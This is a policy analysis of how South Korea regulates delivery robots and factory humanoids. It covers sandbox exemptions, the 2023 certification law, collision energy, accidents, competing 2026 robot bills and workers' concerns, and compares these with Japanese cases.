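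Keeping the 6 km/h limit for notified robots, with a stricter procedure for faster ones, therefore seems sensible. But the category limits only a robot's size and speed, not its weight. A firm in Higashi-Osaka has used a delivery robot, outside the notification system, to carry 100 kilograms of screws. A robot that weighed 300 kilograms with its load could meet the published size and speed limits and would hit a pedestrian with three times the energy of Panasonic's robot. A weight limit would exclude such heavy robots without slowing those now in service.

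## Korea's path from delivery-robot trials to certification

South Korea passed the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* in 2008, but for 15 years it had no rules on where robots could travel, and no law let them use the pavement. The Act defines an intelligent robot as a mechanical device that perceives its surroundings, judges the situation and "moves voluntarily". Its purpose is to improve citizens' lives and the economy by promoting the robot industry. It requires the government to produce a plan for the industry every five years. It also created "robotlands", areas with exhibition halls and other places to show robots in use, and tax-favoured investment companies for robot ventures.

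The 2008 Act provides for a robot ethics charter, a code of conduct for the people who develop, make and use robots, but states only that the government "may" enact it. The industry ministry had promised in March 2007 to finish a charter that year. According to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007), it would cover the development of robots, the ethics of using them, and standards for rebuilding and destroying them. A 12-person task force, including scientists, doctors and psychologists, worked on the text (*Robots face the law in South Korea*, 2007).

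The government never issued the robot ethics charter. *로봇·피지컬 AI 입법 속도 내는데…안전·책임 기준 '제각각'* (이, 2026) reports that Kim Jun, a team leader at the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement (KIRIA), told a seminar in November 2026 that the charter had got no further than discussion of a draft. The Act's enforcement decree, in the version from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024), still has articles on an ethics advisory committee and the charter's contents.

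### Trials by exemption

Street robots needed changes to other laws. Lee explains in *Office for Government Policy Coordination to Amend Road Traffic Act* that traffic law still classed delivery robots as vehicles in January 2022 and kept them off pavements and crossings. Powered devices could enter parks only if they weighed less than 30 kilograms and stayed below 25 km/h. Most delivery robots met the speed limit, travelling at about 5 km/h, but were too heavy.

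From December 2019, firms could avoid these rules by getting a demonstration exemption through a regulatory sandbox. The firm applies, sometimes together with a city, to one of several ministries. The industry ministry has a committee for "industrial convergence", the science ministry has one for information technology, and the land ministry has separate schemes for smart cities and for mobility. The authorities whose rules would be waived propose conditions, and the committee decides. An exemption normally lasts up to two years, and the firm can extend it once.

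Twelve delivery-robot trials were under way in January 2022. Firms still use the sandbox for less familiar machines, including humanoids. In October 2026 the industry ministry's committee considered Maum AI's plan to send six four-legged robots on patrol along riverside paths and in parks in Cheonan (방, 2026, *마음AI, 4족보행 로봇 보행자도로 순찰 규제특례 심의*). At about the same time, the land ministry's mobility committee approved 13 trials, including one of a robot that directs traffic at roadworks (주, 2026, *밤에 산불 끄는 드론·도로 공사장 지키는 자율주행 신호수 로봇 실증 허가*).

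### The conditions for one robot

Mobin makes delivery robots that can climb stairs. The land ministry approved a trial of the robots in August 2022, and the trial began in March 2023. The firm needed relief from three laws, on road traffic, pedestrian safety and personal information. Smart City Korea's *Self-driving delivery robot service* lists 21 conditions for the trial.

Before going outdoors, the robot had to pass an indoor safety test at KIRIA. The authorities worried that it might fall onto a pedestrian, so they wanted the test to include poor surfaces and resemble the tests for ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots.

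On the street, Mobin had to meet conditions such as these:

- The robot keeps to a named course on pavements wide enough for people to get past. Bad surfaces and high kerbs on the course need repair before the trial starts.
- It stays off the street in strong wind, heavy rain and fog, and at busy times such as the commute and the school run.
- It stops when people are near and waits until they have passed. It also carries signs and a voice warning, because many pedestrians are looking at their phones.
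- In protected areas, its speed takes account of slow walkers. The permit gives 0.8 metres per second, just under 3 km/h, as a reference.
- A member of staff with a driving licence goes with the robot and counts as its driver.
- The firm has insurance, and stops the trial immediately if a pedestrian is hurt in an accident.

A driving licence is poor preparation for looking after a stair-climbing robot, but requiring one made legal sense because it gave the police a driver to hold responsible for a traffic offence or an accident.

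The privacy exemption covered the robot's camera, since a robot can't get consent from everyone it passes. Mobin could film if it put up notices explaining when, where and why it was filming, and made people in the footage unidentifiable. It had to delete personal images promptly after each delivery, but could keep what it needed to handle a complaint or an accident. To train its software on the footage, it had to anonymise the images irreversibly and destroy the originals.

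These terms protected passers-by but made safety research somewhat harder. A near miss is not an accident and usually doesn't lead to a complaint, so the firm would have had to delete the most informative images of it. Another robot maker, Neubility, returned to the sandbox because of this kind of restriction. In January 2024 the science ministry's committee let it use original footage to improve its robots' driving, with privacy safeguards, according to Asia Economy's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots*.

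Korea dropped its requirement for human attendants faster than Tsukuba did. In January 2022 the government promised to relax the requirement within six months, but Mobin's permit that August still included it. A permit from July 2023, described in Smart City Korea's *Self-driving mobility service pilot project* (2023), required staff on site only where remote control was difficult. Smart City Korea's *Intelligent robot crime prevention and early morning delivery* describes an October 2023 permit for the city of Suwon that made a remote operator responsible for several robots. The robots were to patrol and deliver parcels around apartment blocks, so the organisers also had to brief residents and get their representatives' consent to filming.

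### The law of November 2023

The industry thought the process was too slow. The government had planned to change the traffic law in 2025 but moved the date up to 2023 after complaints. Even then, a columnist in Asia Economy's *[Inside Chodong] Robots Want to Work More* put Korea seven or eight years behind the United States, where more than 20 states had laws for delivery robots.

An amendment to the Road Traffic Act took effect on 19 October 2023, and one to the 2008 robot Act followed on 17 November. Together they created the category of *outdoor mobile robot*, broadly a robot that travels outdoors by itself or under remote control for work such as delivery. Once certified, such a robot counts as a pedestrian. Shin and Jeong explain in *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks* that it can use pavements nationwide without an exemption, but must not jaywalk or cross on red.

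Anyone who operates such a robot must insure it. The industry ministry appointed the Korea Association of Robot Industry, a trade body, to help arrange affordable policies. Police rules also require operators to run the robot safely, according to IoT World Today's *Mobile Sidewalk Robots Approved in South Korea*. The current Act's table of contents lists articles on certificate revocation, hearings and fines (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2025). No case of a firm losing its certificate has been widely publicized.

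Two of the conditions in Mobin's permit became general rules. The indoor test developed into certification, and insurance became compulsory. The limits on hours and weather no longer seem to apply, because the delivery platform Baemin runs its robots for 14 hours a day and kept them delivering through the rainy season in July 2026.

### Weight and speed

A certified robot can weigh up to 500 kilograms and be up to 80 centimetres wide, according to *The utilization of outdoor mobile robots for delivery* (2023), a consultancy's summary. Its speed limit is between 5 and 15 km/h, depending on its weight. 전 (2026) reports in *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상* that the limit is 15 km/h for robots of up to 100 kilograms and 10 km/h for those just above that weight.

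The table shows how much energy the robots carry into a collision. The figures for Robotis's Gaemi, Neubility's Neubie and Baemin's Dilly X2 come from Smart City Korea's product guide, *Autonomous Outdoor Delivery Robot*. Those for the other two come from press reports of their certificates, *HyundaiMotor's Robot Hits the Streets* (Shin, 2026) and *배민, 새 로봇 인증 취득해 다음달 출격…자율주행 배달 성능도 UP* (현, 2026).

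| Robot | Maximum weight | Top speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neubie | 81.5 kg | 5.7 km/h | 100 joules |
| Gaemi | 97 kg | 7.2 km/h | 190 joules |
| Dilly X3-R 1.4 | 99.8 kg | 9 km/h | 310 joules |
| Dilly X2 | 128 kg | 9 km/h | 400 joules |
| Hyundai MobED Pro | 132.5 kg | 10 km/h | 510 joules |
| *Legal limit, heaviest class* | 500 kg | 5 km/h | 480 joules |
| *Legal limit, lightest class* | 100 kg | 15 km/h | 870 joules |

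Tying speed to weight is a good idea, but the lightest class gets too generous a limit. A 100-kilogram robot at 15 km/h would hit a pedestrian with nearly twice the energy of a 500-kilogram robot at 5 km/h, and about six times that of a 100-kilogram robot at Japan's limit of 6 km/h. (Energy is not the only danger. The heavy robot would be worse to get trapped under.)

The newest Dilly delivery robot shows how a weight threshold affects design. Baemin's operator, Woowa Brothers, made it 8% lighter than the previous model, partly by replacing plastic panels with foam, and so brought it just below 100 kilograms. *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (Ko, 2026) gives its top speed as 15 km/h, the limit for its new weight class, but it is certified for only 9 km/h. At 9 km/h, the lower weight makes the robot safer. If the company later had it certified for 15 km/h, it could carry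 twice as much kinetic energy as its heavier predecessor was allowed to.

### What the certificate tests

The industry ministry's notice on certification, No. 2025-021 in the current version listed by TÜV Rheinland's *Procedures and Standards for Outdoor Mobile Robot Operation Safety Certification*, sets out the procedure and the standards. KIRIA assesses the robot against 16 items, which include the following:

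- *Movement:* speed control, and stability while moving.
- *Avoiding collisions:* obstacle detection and the emergency stop.
- *Route:* staying within the permitted operating area, and using pedestrian crossings.
- *Control:* the control devices, remote operation and security.

Lim (2024), in *Delivery 'quickly' despite hill obstacles‥'Certified robot' on the street*, describes some of these tests, which check whether the robot holds a constant speed, whether it tips over on a slope and how it responds when it loses its connection.

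Slopes affect braking as well as balance. The certificates for the MobED Pro and the newest Dilly both allow slopes of up to 10 degrees, at no more than 5.86 km/h. Suppose a robot's brakes can slow it by 3 metres per second every second on level ground. From 9 km/h, it stops in about one metre. On a 10-degree downhill slope, gravity cancels more than half of the braking, and the robot needs 2.4 metres to stop from the same speed. At 5.86 km/h on that slope, it again stops in about one metre.

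The right response to a lost connection is harder to define. A robot on a pavement can normally just stop, but one that stops halfway across a road is in the path of cars. A tester therefore also has to know where the robot will be when the signal fails.

Crossings are difficult for other reasons too. The robot has to recognise the signal, usually by camera, and some crossings have no signal. Drivers also have to notice a low robot. Song (2024) reports in *Avoiding Obstacles and Slowing Down with 'AI Eyes'* that the Gaemi is 73 centimetres tall and that its maker added a flag so drivers could see it more easily.

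A maker can now skip the crossing test and accept a restricted certificate. Hyundai did this with the MobED Pro, certified in June 2026. The robot may not use pedestrian crossings, and its operator has to keep it in sight because its remote control works only over short distances. It will therefore probably start in places such as factories, campuses and parks. This is a sensible use of certification, because the maker can deploy the robot where it has shown it to be safe and seek wider certification later.

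Like Japan's Robot Delivery Association, KIRIA has a conflict of interest, since the 2008 Act gives it the job of promoting the industry whose robots it now certifies. Its engineers have tested delivery robots since the sandbox trials and probably know the robots' faults better than anyone else in Korea. Publishing the test results would help outsiders judge whether KIRIA is too lenient.

Certification also has to account for later changes to the robot. The ministry's rules provide for follow-up after certification, as Korea told the World Trade Organization in TBT WTO Indonesia's *Public Notice on Enactment Proposal for Outdoor Mobile Robot Operation Safety Certification*. Kim argued at the seminar that recertifying a robot after every change would burden firms heavily, and wants to separate minor changes from major ones. This distinction is reasonable for a new cargo lid but harder to draw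 for software, since a small change to how the robot recognises obstacles could matter more than a new set of wheels.

### Certified robots in service

Robotis and Neubility received the first certificates on 31 January 2024, about ten weeks after the law took effect. Neubility had been running robots at 15 sites under exemptions and could now expand nationwide. Its robots deliver food in Seoul's Gangnam area and in Songdo, a new district of Incheon. Robotis's Gaemi robot collects recycling and patrols a park in western Seoul.

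Baemin's Dilly became the sixth certified robot in August 2024, according to Asia Economy's *Baemin, Countdown to Deployment of Delivery Robots on Site*. A newer Dilly followed in June 2025, and the two certificates issued in summer 2026 bring the total to at least nine models.

Baemin has published the most detailed figures on a delivery-robot service. The service began in February 2025 with four robots delivering groceries from one store in Gangnam to addresses within 1.5 kilometres. It now has more than 20 robots and a radius of about 2.5 kilometres, according to *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026). *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026) reports that the fleet's monthly distance rose from 56 kilometres at the start to more than 7,000, and that its total distance has passed 40,000 kilometres.

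The robots cover 99.2% of that distance without human intervention. The remaining 0.8% is about 56 kilometres a month, as much as the whole fleet drove at the beginning. At 5 km/h, driving it remotely would take about 11 of the month's roughly 420 service hours. This helps explain why one person can now look after more than 20 robots, whereas at the launch one person had to watch two or three constantly. Japan still limits each person to four notified robots.

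The percentage is better evidence about labour costs than about safety because it measures the share of distance driven autonomously. If a supervisor takes over for the six metres of a narrow crossing, the percentage barely changes, although those six metres may be the most dangerous part of the trip. A regulator would learn more from the number of interventions, the reason for each, and the number of times two robots needed help at once.

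### Accidents and complaints

Public evidence about accidents comes mostly from news stories, which tend to cover unusual cases. On 28 September 2026, a police patrol robot in Goyang, near Seoul, ran into a folding table and broke about 20 flowerpots. According to *도로 순찰하던 AI 로봇, 테이블 들이받아 화분 20여 개 '와장창'* (김, 2026), the robot had failed to recognise the lower part of the table as an obstacle. The police planned to pay for the damage from insurance. A folding table is mostly empty space at the height of a small robot, and testers cannot try every piece of street furniture. Collecting accident reports from every operator, as the Japanese association plans to do, would be an easy way to find such gaps in testing.

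A more serious injury happened indoors, when a child collided with a restaurant robot carrying hot beef soup and suffered second-degree burns, according to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026). The certificate for outdoor mobile robots does not cover serving robots. Korea wrote its strictest rules for robots on pavements because traffic law had kept them out, but no comparable ban had drawn lawmakers' attention to restaurants. A robot that carries hot soup among children, even slowly, arguably needs a test at least as much as one that travels on pavements.

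Residents also complain about outdoor robots that are both certified and insured. Kim attributed these complaints to a lack of public agreement about living with robots, such as whether a person or a robot should get into a crowded lift first. Others worry that robots will take up walking space or replace delivery riders.

But some residents prefer robots. Some apartment complexes in Seoul require human riders to give personal details and ban their motorcycles, while one in the Seocho district lets delivery robots in, according to *문앞까지 배달하는 '로봇'…아파트 배달 갈등 해법 될까* (현, 2026). Riders might reasonably find this difference in treatment insulting.

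A code of conduct for users could settle who goes first in a lift, which a safety test can't. Kim still wants a charter, along with education and public campaigns. The charter planned in 2007 probably would not have helped much, because its drafters had no delivery robots to observe. People who now share lifts with these robots could write a more useful one.

### Who is responsible when a pedestrian is a robot

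On 5 June 2026, a driver turning right into an alley took care to avoid a pedestrian and a motorcyclist but hit a delivery robot. Most people who commented on the video online saw a collision between two vehicles. 김 (2026) reports in *우회전하다 '배달 로봇' 들이받았는데…'차 대 보행자' 사고일까?* that the lawyer Han Moon-chul instead considered it an accident between a car and a pedestrian, because the Road Traffic Act's definition of a pedestrian includes outdoor mobile robots. Han still assigned the driver no blame, because people in the alley had stepped aside while the robot, which the driver could not see, only stopped.

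This is one lawyer's opinion and not a court ruling, but it shows that pedestrian status determines only where a robot may travel and which signals it must obey. It doesn't determine who was at fault or make damage to a robot count as injury to a person. Han's criticism also raises a problem for designers, because stopping when in doubt protects people on a pavement but can leave the robot where a driver will hit it in an alley shared with cars.

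If a robot instead knocks over an elderly man on the pavement, traffic law treats the collision as one between two pedestrians. If both were people, a court would ask which had been careless. With a robot, it has to look at the operator, the remote supervisor and the maker. The operator's insurance should pay the man, but the insurer may then try to recover the money from the maker.

Mobin's permit handled supervision crudely, relying on a named driver who walked beside the robot. A person supervising more than 20 robots cannot watch each one, so the law needs another definition of careful supervision. 이 reports that detailed rules on responsibility and compensation for victims are still unsettled, although bills introduced in 2026 propose standard contracts, an accident investigation committee and insurance that pays first.

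A certificate would be useful evidence for the maker in such a case, but Kim warned that the ministry's approval of a product does not make its use safe. The injured man's lawyer could accept that the robot passed all 16 items and still ask why it was on that pavement at that hour.

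## Korea's humanoid factory trials and rival robot bills of 2026

Humanoids in Korean factories are about where delivery robots were in December 2019. An employer who wants one to work among people needs a demonstration exemption, because the rules were written for robot arms bolted to the factory floor, just as the rules that covered delivery robots were written for vehicles with drivers.

### The fence rule

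Korean workplace safety rules require employers to separate industrial robots from workers with a fence or a comparable safeguard. A fence suits an arm that repeats the same movements in one place, but firms want humanoids to walk to wherever there is work and share tasks with people. An industry source complained in 전자신문's *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응* (2026) that, under the current rules, someone would have to put up a barrier every time the robot moved. Some firms have devised their own safeguards for trials, but they had to redesign the work area. Much of a humanoid's appeal is that it can join an existing production line without such changes.

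The rules do include standards for collaborative robots, which are designed to work alongside people. According to the lawyer 이현승 (2026), in *산업현장의 지능형 로봇 규제 방향*, a humanoid that shares a task with a person would have to meet them. But a typical collaborative robot is a slow, weak arm on a fixed base, and 이현승 expects humanoids to need their own safety and inspection standards.

Wheeled robots had already raised a similar problem. In 2020 the government approved a regulatory free zone in Daegu for mobile collaborative robots, with exemptions for 18 operators, as Park describes in *Daegu City Designated as Free Zone for 'Mobile Collaborative Robots'*. In 2026 the government was still promising employers a guideline on when a mobile industrial robot may work without a fence.

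### Twenty robots at four firms

On 13 October 2026 the industry ministry's sandbox committee approved a trial of 20 mobile humanoids made by the Korean firm Robros. They will work in the same space as employees or right next to it. PCWPlus' *Megjött a jövő* lists the four host firms and the tasks:

- Nepes, a semiconductor company, will have them clean parts used in chip packaging.
- Sungwoo Hitech, a car parts maker, will have them position body panels.
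- HD Hyundai Samho, a shipyard, will have them stack scaffolding brackets.
- Delivery Lab, a logistics firm, will have them move packing materials for chilled goods.

All four jobs consist of picking things up and putting them down, which is a sensible place to start. Their risks still differ a good deal, since a dropped steel bracket can break a foot while a dropped empty chilled-goods box is only a nuisance.

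The Korean committee that approved 20 humanoids for factory tests in 2026 had already cleared two-legged humanoids for industrial trials in September 2025, according to Asia Economy's *Demonstration of Bipedal Humanoid Robot Equipped with AI*. Asia Economy's *K-Humanoids Accelerate Factory Deployment... 'Money-Making Robots' to Debut at CES* reports that Robros's robots then helped with assembly and transport in LG Electronics' appliance factories, and Rainbow Robotics' robots replaced lenses in laser equipment at Samsung Display. 星島日報's *南韓放寬安全規例，批准首批20台人形機械人進入工廠測試* (2026) therefore isn't quite right to call the new trial the first time Korea has let humanoids onto production lines. The trial is notable because it covers four industries at once and because the government wants to use its data to rewrite the safety standards.

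The industry ministry led the approval. *‘안전펜스’ 갇혔던 로봇, 족쇄 풀려…반복 자동화 넘어 ‘M.AX 혁신’ 신호탄* (서, 2026) describes a joint effort with the ministries responsible for safety and data, and mentions security standards planned for 2028. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, told the committee that investment stalls when rules can't keep up with AI.

Exemptions of this kind normally run for up to two years, with one extension. Press coverage focused on productivity and said little about what protects the workers in place of the fence. PCWPlus notes only that the exemption does not abolish the safety rules. A published list of conditions, like the one for Mobin's delivery robot, would be useful to other employers and even more useful to the people working beside the robots.

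### What could replace the fence

The two main alternatives to a safety fence are making the robot stop before anyone reaches it and making it so slow and weak that contact does little harm. Both work less well on a robot that has to balance.

The first issue is stopping distance. Suppose an employee walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a humanoid that is approaching at 1 metre per second. The sensors and controller need 0.2 seconds to react, and the robot needs another 0.5 seconds to stop. In those 0.7 seconds the employee covers 1.1 metres. The robot covers 0.2 metres before it starts to brake and about 0.25 metres while braking. The sensors must therefore detect the employee from nearly 1.6 metres away for the robot to stop before the two collide.

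That distance would be enough for a stable machine on wheels. A humanoid may fall over as it stops, so a cautious engineer would add its height, say 1.7 metres, for a total of about 3.3 metres. A robot that halts whenever someone comes that close would get little done in a busy workshop and could not hand anyone a part.

Making the robot slow and weak has a similar flaw. A 60-kilogram humanoid walking at 1 metre per second has 30 joules of kinetic energy, less than any of the delivery robots certified for Korean pavements. But if it topples and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 470 joules, nearly as much as Korea's heaviest permitted pavement robot carries at its speed limit. A lower walking speed hardly reduces the energy of the fall, though a person underneath would not absorb all of it.

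Falls are only one of the hazards that 전자신문 lists as special to humanoids or worse in them:

- *Contact.* Joints that can lift a car panel can also trap an arm, and a humanoid has many more joints than a factory arm.
- *Dropped objects.* As with the care robot that lifts residents out of bed, cutting the power can cause an accident, here because the hand may open.
- *AI misjudgement.* The robot might take a gloved hand for a part, or let go of a bracket that is not yet on the stack. Every motor and sensor could be in perfect order.

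A fence protects against all of these at once without anyone having to predict how the robot will fail, while each substitute deals with a failure that an engineer has thought of. This is a good argument for keeping the fence until laboratories can test the alternatives.

The experts 서 cites expect the opposite, that humanoids will reduce industrial accidents. They may well be right about shipyards, where people do heavy work in dangerous places. But the trial's 20 robots can't settle the question. If each works 2,000 hours a year for two years, the trial will produce 80,000 robot-hours. Even if the robots injure no one in that time, the true rate could be as high as one injury every 27,000 hours, by the rule of thumb applied earlier to Tsukuba's Segways. At that rate, a thousand robots working the same hours would injure about 75 people a year. The trial will be much more informative if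 Robros and its hosts also record each stumble, dropped part and unexpected stop.

### Buying robots before the tests exist

The Korean government has proposed spending 3.1 trillion won on physical AI in 2027, more than triple the 2026 figure (Chen, 2026, *China's humanoids go job hunting amid Korea's bets on physical AI*). It plans to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots of various kinds in 2027 and about 5,000 in total by 2030. The 2027 batch includes 250 Korean humanoids for universities and state research institutes, and the government plans to increase the number of humanoids to 1,080 by 2030.

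전자신문 sets these dates against those for the safety work:

| Planned date | Purchases | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | | Humanoid safety guide |
| Early 2027 | | Guideline on fences for mobile robots |
| 2027 | First 250 humanoids | |
| About 2029 at the earliest | | Dedicated international standard |
| 2030 | 1,080 humanoids in total | Humanoid certification centre in Daegu |

(The first two dates come from a later announcement.) Most Korean humanoid makers also have little experience of mass production, so the early machines may vary in quality. Sending the first ones to universities and research institutes reduces the danger, since many people there know how to handle a prototype, but it protects cleaners and visitors less.

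The international standard is slow because ISO is still extending its test criteria from existing standards such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots. The most relevant project is ISO 25785-1, a planned safety standard for industrial mobile robots that stay upright only through active control, which ISO had not finished by late 2026.

Existing product approvals mostly concern things other than physical safety. For example, Chen reports that the Chinese humanoid maker Ubtech adapted its communications modules and radio settings to get Korea's general KC certificate. These changes prevent interference with other equipment, but a factory manager can't learn from them what happens when the robot trips over a cable.

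Korean officials have begun work on interim measures. In October, KIRIA, which certifies delivery robots, and other bodies were discussing a draft humanoid guideline with the ministries. Later that month, at a meeting chaired by the president, officials promised the two guides in the table and a certification scheme for outdoor robots without wheels, according to *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다* (김, 2026). As of early December, neither guide was overdue.

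The humanoid guide would rightly be published before the first purchases, but only about eleven weeks after the committee approved the Robros trial, too early to learn much from the trial. The ministries will presumably have to revise the guide within a year or two, and it would help if they promised this from the start.

Legged robots outdoors need their own certificate because the existing one is designed for wheeled robots. Police and local governments could use legged robots in several ways. 이데일리's *'4족보행 로봇' 도심 순찰길 열린다…정부, 규제 문턱 낮춘다* (2026) describes a hypothetical four-legged robot that detects a rising river and warns people on the path beside it, or finds someone who has collapsed out of view of the security cameras. A certification test would have to cover what the robot does after it loses power, as with Waseda's walking robots.

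Private firms are also developing safety checks. Humanoid maker Robros and the robot safety company Safetics agreed on 4 November to develop a way of checking humanoids at the sites where they will work, according to 이데일리's *휴머노이드 안전하게 쓰려면…로브로스·세이프틱스 협력* (2026). They plan joint projects for universities and research institutes, the same customers who will get the government's first humanoids. Checking the site as well as the robot makes sense, since a robot that is safe in a spacious laboratory may be dangerous in a narrow corridor. But until an official body can review the results, buyers will depend on checks by the maker's business partner.

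China is writing standards for humanoid robots while the robots are already at work. According to 전자신문, the government and companies collect data from trials and use it to draft guidelines and national standards in parallel. Ubtech, Unitree, AgiBot and other leading makers are working with research and testing institutes on separate requirements for general, industrial, household and public-service use. The data should be plentiful, as Shanghai alone aims to have 8,000 humanoids in factories by 2028. Splitting the standards by use is attractive because a robot falling in a fenced workshop poses different risks from one falling in a nursery. However, as with Japan's delivery robots, the makers are helping to write their own requirements.

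### Five bills from three ministries

Korean legislators introduced five robot bills between June and November 2026. They fall under three ministries, which disagree about what a robot law should regulate:

| Ministry | Bills | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, Industry and Resources | Two complete revisions of the 2008 robot Act | Safety of the robot as a product |
| Land, Infrastructure and Transport | Two special acts on mobile robots | Safety of the places where robots are used |
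| Science and ICT | One special act on physical AI | Physical AI as such |

If a delivery robot trips a passenger in a crowded railway station, an investigator working under a law about products would examine the robot's sensors and brakes, and whether the maker had them certified. A law about places would raise other questions, such as who let the robot into the station at rush hour and whether it had room to pass. An investigator would want to ask both sets of questions, but a gap between the two laws could leave nobody responsible for answering them.

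이 reports that Kim Jun of KIRIA hopes the legislature will merge the approaches into a compromise bill. Kim also thought it unrealistic to expect one law to solve everything or list every case. A merged bill could have the industry ministry regulate the robot and the land ministry regulate the place where it operates, much as Japanese law has separate rules for vehicles and traffic. The two ministries would then have to share accident reports, which is simple to require by law but harder to sustain.

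Han Byung-do, floor leader of the Democratic Party, introduced one of the land ministry's bills on 3 September. Its full name refers to both the safe use of mobile robots and their faster commercialisation, according to 이데일리's *"일상의 이동로봇, 상용화·안전 통합 지원"…한병도, '로봇특별법' 발의* (2026). It would provide exemptions, public funding and safety management, and create promotion districts for mobile robots. 헤럴드경제's *한병도, ‘로봇특별법’ 발의…이동로봇 상용화·안전관리 통합 지원* (2026) adds that Han wants the city of Iksan to become a hub for new industries. The bill is therefore partly about attracting business to places, as well as keeping them safe.

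The case for a law on physical AI is that the same model might control a delivery robot, a factory humanoid and a machine in a hospital, and neither of the other approaches covers the model itself. Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since early 2026 and requires firms that provide "high-impact" AI to meet transparency and risk-management duties. Among physical systems, only self-driving cars count as high-impact so far, according to 이현승, who expects calls to add humanoids. Adding them to the list would be quicker than passing a new act, but it would not address fences.

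On accidents, the bills have more in common. Between them they contain three arrangements, which depend on one another more than a list suggests.

Insurance that pays out before anyone has established fault would add little for employees, who can usually claim on industrial accident insurance. It would do more for members of the public, such as the child burned by soup from a restaurant robot, because the compulsory insurance for pavement robots does not cover indoor robots.

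*Standard contracts* would set in advance how the maker, the operator and others divide responsibility if the insurer later brings a claim against them. The contracts can't bind the victim, who didn't sign them, and they work only if someone can find out what went wrong.

That would be the job of an accident investigation committee. For a robot with a learned model, the committee would need the sensor recordings and the exact version of the software that was running. If the firm updates its robots after the accident without keeping a copy of the old version, some of the evidence is lost. Requiring firms to preserve both would be a small addition to any of the bills.

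The criteria for applying all three are still undecided. They will determine, for example, how serious an accident must be before the committee investigates and how much the insurer must pay.

### The argument for waiting

The lawyer 이현승 would allow robots first and regulate later, provided that firms hand over technical information and data from use, and that the government learns to check them. 이현승 argues that lawmakers can write preventive rules only once they have enough experience of dealing with problems after they occur, and that rules based on today's robots could soon be obsolete.

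The second point is persuasive. A minimum joint strength or a fixed list of sensors would probably be outdated by 2030. 이현승's own example, the right to an explanation of an automated decision, is weaker. Lawmakers created that right because models could not produce explanations. Newer models for self-driving cars can, so 이현승 thinks the right may lose its purpose. But the explanation a model produces may not be what made the car turn, and an accident investigator would still want to know what did.

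If lawmakers wait while the government gathers experience, the workers next to the robots bear the risk. Waiting is easier to defend if the exemptions produce evidence, but 이현승 concedes that sandbox trials produce limited evidence because each permit covers one applicant's project. Lawmakers could also act now on accident reports, software preservation and compensation for victims, which will be necessary whatever the robots look like.

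### A menu of 320 exemptions

While the five bills add rules for robots, another bill would make it easier to get exemptions from existing ones. It would create large special zones for strategic industries, with about 320 exemptions, the most in any single Korean law. The idea comes from an April plan for "mega special zones". In the robot zones, according to Asia Economy's *Easing Regulations and Boosting Investment*, unmanned firefighting robots could use the roads, delivery robots and other outdoor machines could operate commercially in parks, and firms could run large-scale industrial tests of humanoids.

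In the procedure 김 describes, local governments and firms draw up a plan together and choose exemptions from a menu. One committee reviews the exemptions, and another reviews the whole plan. After the prime minister approves it, the industry minister designates the zone.

If a rule is not on the menu, applicants can ask the government to suspend or relax it for a set period. The bill is also meant to speed up sandbox decisions and make trial periods more flexible.

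This would fix a weakness of the older schemes that Tsukuba complained about in Japan. A firm that wants to repeat a trial in another city would not have to argue for the same exemption from the beginning. The menu makes less sense for exemptions whose risks depend on the site. A delivery robot poses much the same risks in any park, but a humanoid that stacks scaffolding brackets needs different safeguards from one that serves lunch. It would be safer to attach conditions to each item on the menu and let the committee add to them.

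The government has not worked out how many of the 320 exemptions are new. Sohn Dong-gyun, the official responsible, said most were new, but he also said the bill included every exemption the ministries could offer. That is a poor way to choose exemptions. A ministry that knows why it has a rule should be able to explain what will replace that rule in the zone.

In October the bill was before the legislature, and the government hoped to pass it during the 2026 session. The government wants at least one zone in each region by mid-2027. Large-scale humanoid trials could therefore begin within months of the fence guideline and years before the certification centre.

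### What workers have asked for

In early 2026, Hyundai Motor's union protested against the company's plans for its own humanoids and demanded an agreement before any started work. PCWPlus reports that workers also want to know how many jobs the machines will eventually replace. The government responds that Korea is short of workers. Both concerns can be justified, since a shipyard may be unable to find welders while a car plant has a full workforce.

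Humanoid makers also need recordings of skilled workers doing the job. Han Jae-kwon, a robotics professor at Hanyang University and chief technology officer of a robot maker, told 星島日報's source that Korea is well placed for this because it has the factories and the skilled workers. Those workers might reasonably ask for something in return, since the robots they help train could replace them.

Unions have a separate objection to the zone bill. One version would let employers keep staff on fixed-term contracts for four years instead of two and average flexible working hours over six months instead of three. It would also make special provision for the top 3% of research staff. Legislators have introduced another version without these changes, and unions, employers and the government are negotiating over the provisions. They are not specific to robots, but a worker whose contract is about to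 expire may hesitate to report a near miss with a humanoid.

An agreement with the workforce would therefore be useful for safety as well as jobs. Employees will spend their whole shift beside the robot, so they are likely to be the first to notice when it starts to stumble. A factory permit could require at least as much consultation with them as Suwon's permit for patrol robots required with residents.

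## What the six cases share and where they differ

Nobody can say yet how the exemption for Korea's factory humanoids will end. The other five cases have run long enough to compare.

| Case | Rule relaxed or added | Who had to prove safety | Data to report | How it ended | Years from first trial to general rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's robot zones | Relaxed vehicle standards and road rules for trials | Trial organiser, to the police | Accidents and regular trial reports | National exemption in 2015, for trials only | 4 for riding robots; none after 22 for walking robots |
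| ISO 13482 | Added a voluntary safety standard | Maker, to a certifier | Nothing to the authorities | Still in force, second edition pending | 5, from the start of Japan's test project |
| Care robots in nursing homes | Added subsidies and insurance payments; relaxed one staffing rule | Homes, if they wanted fewer staff | Residents' quality of life and staff hours, from homes that claim the payment | Still running | 9, from the first subsidies to the insurance payment |
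| Japan's pavement robots | Added a legal category with notification | Operator, in the file it submits | Robot, route and contact details; accident scheme still in preparation in May 2026 | Permanent since April 2023 | 12, from Tsukuba's first road trials |
| Korea's delivery robots | Relaxed traffic, park and privacy rules, then added certification and insurance | Maker, to KIRIA | Varied by permit; no published accident total | A law replaced the exemptions in November 2023 | 4 |
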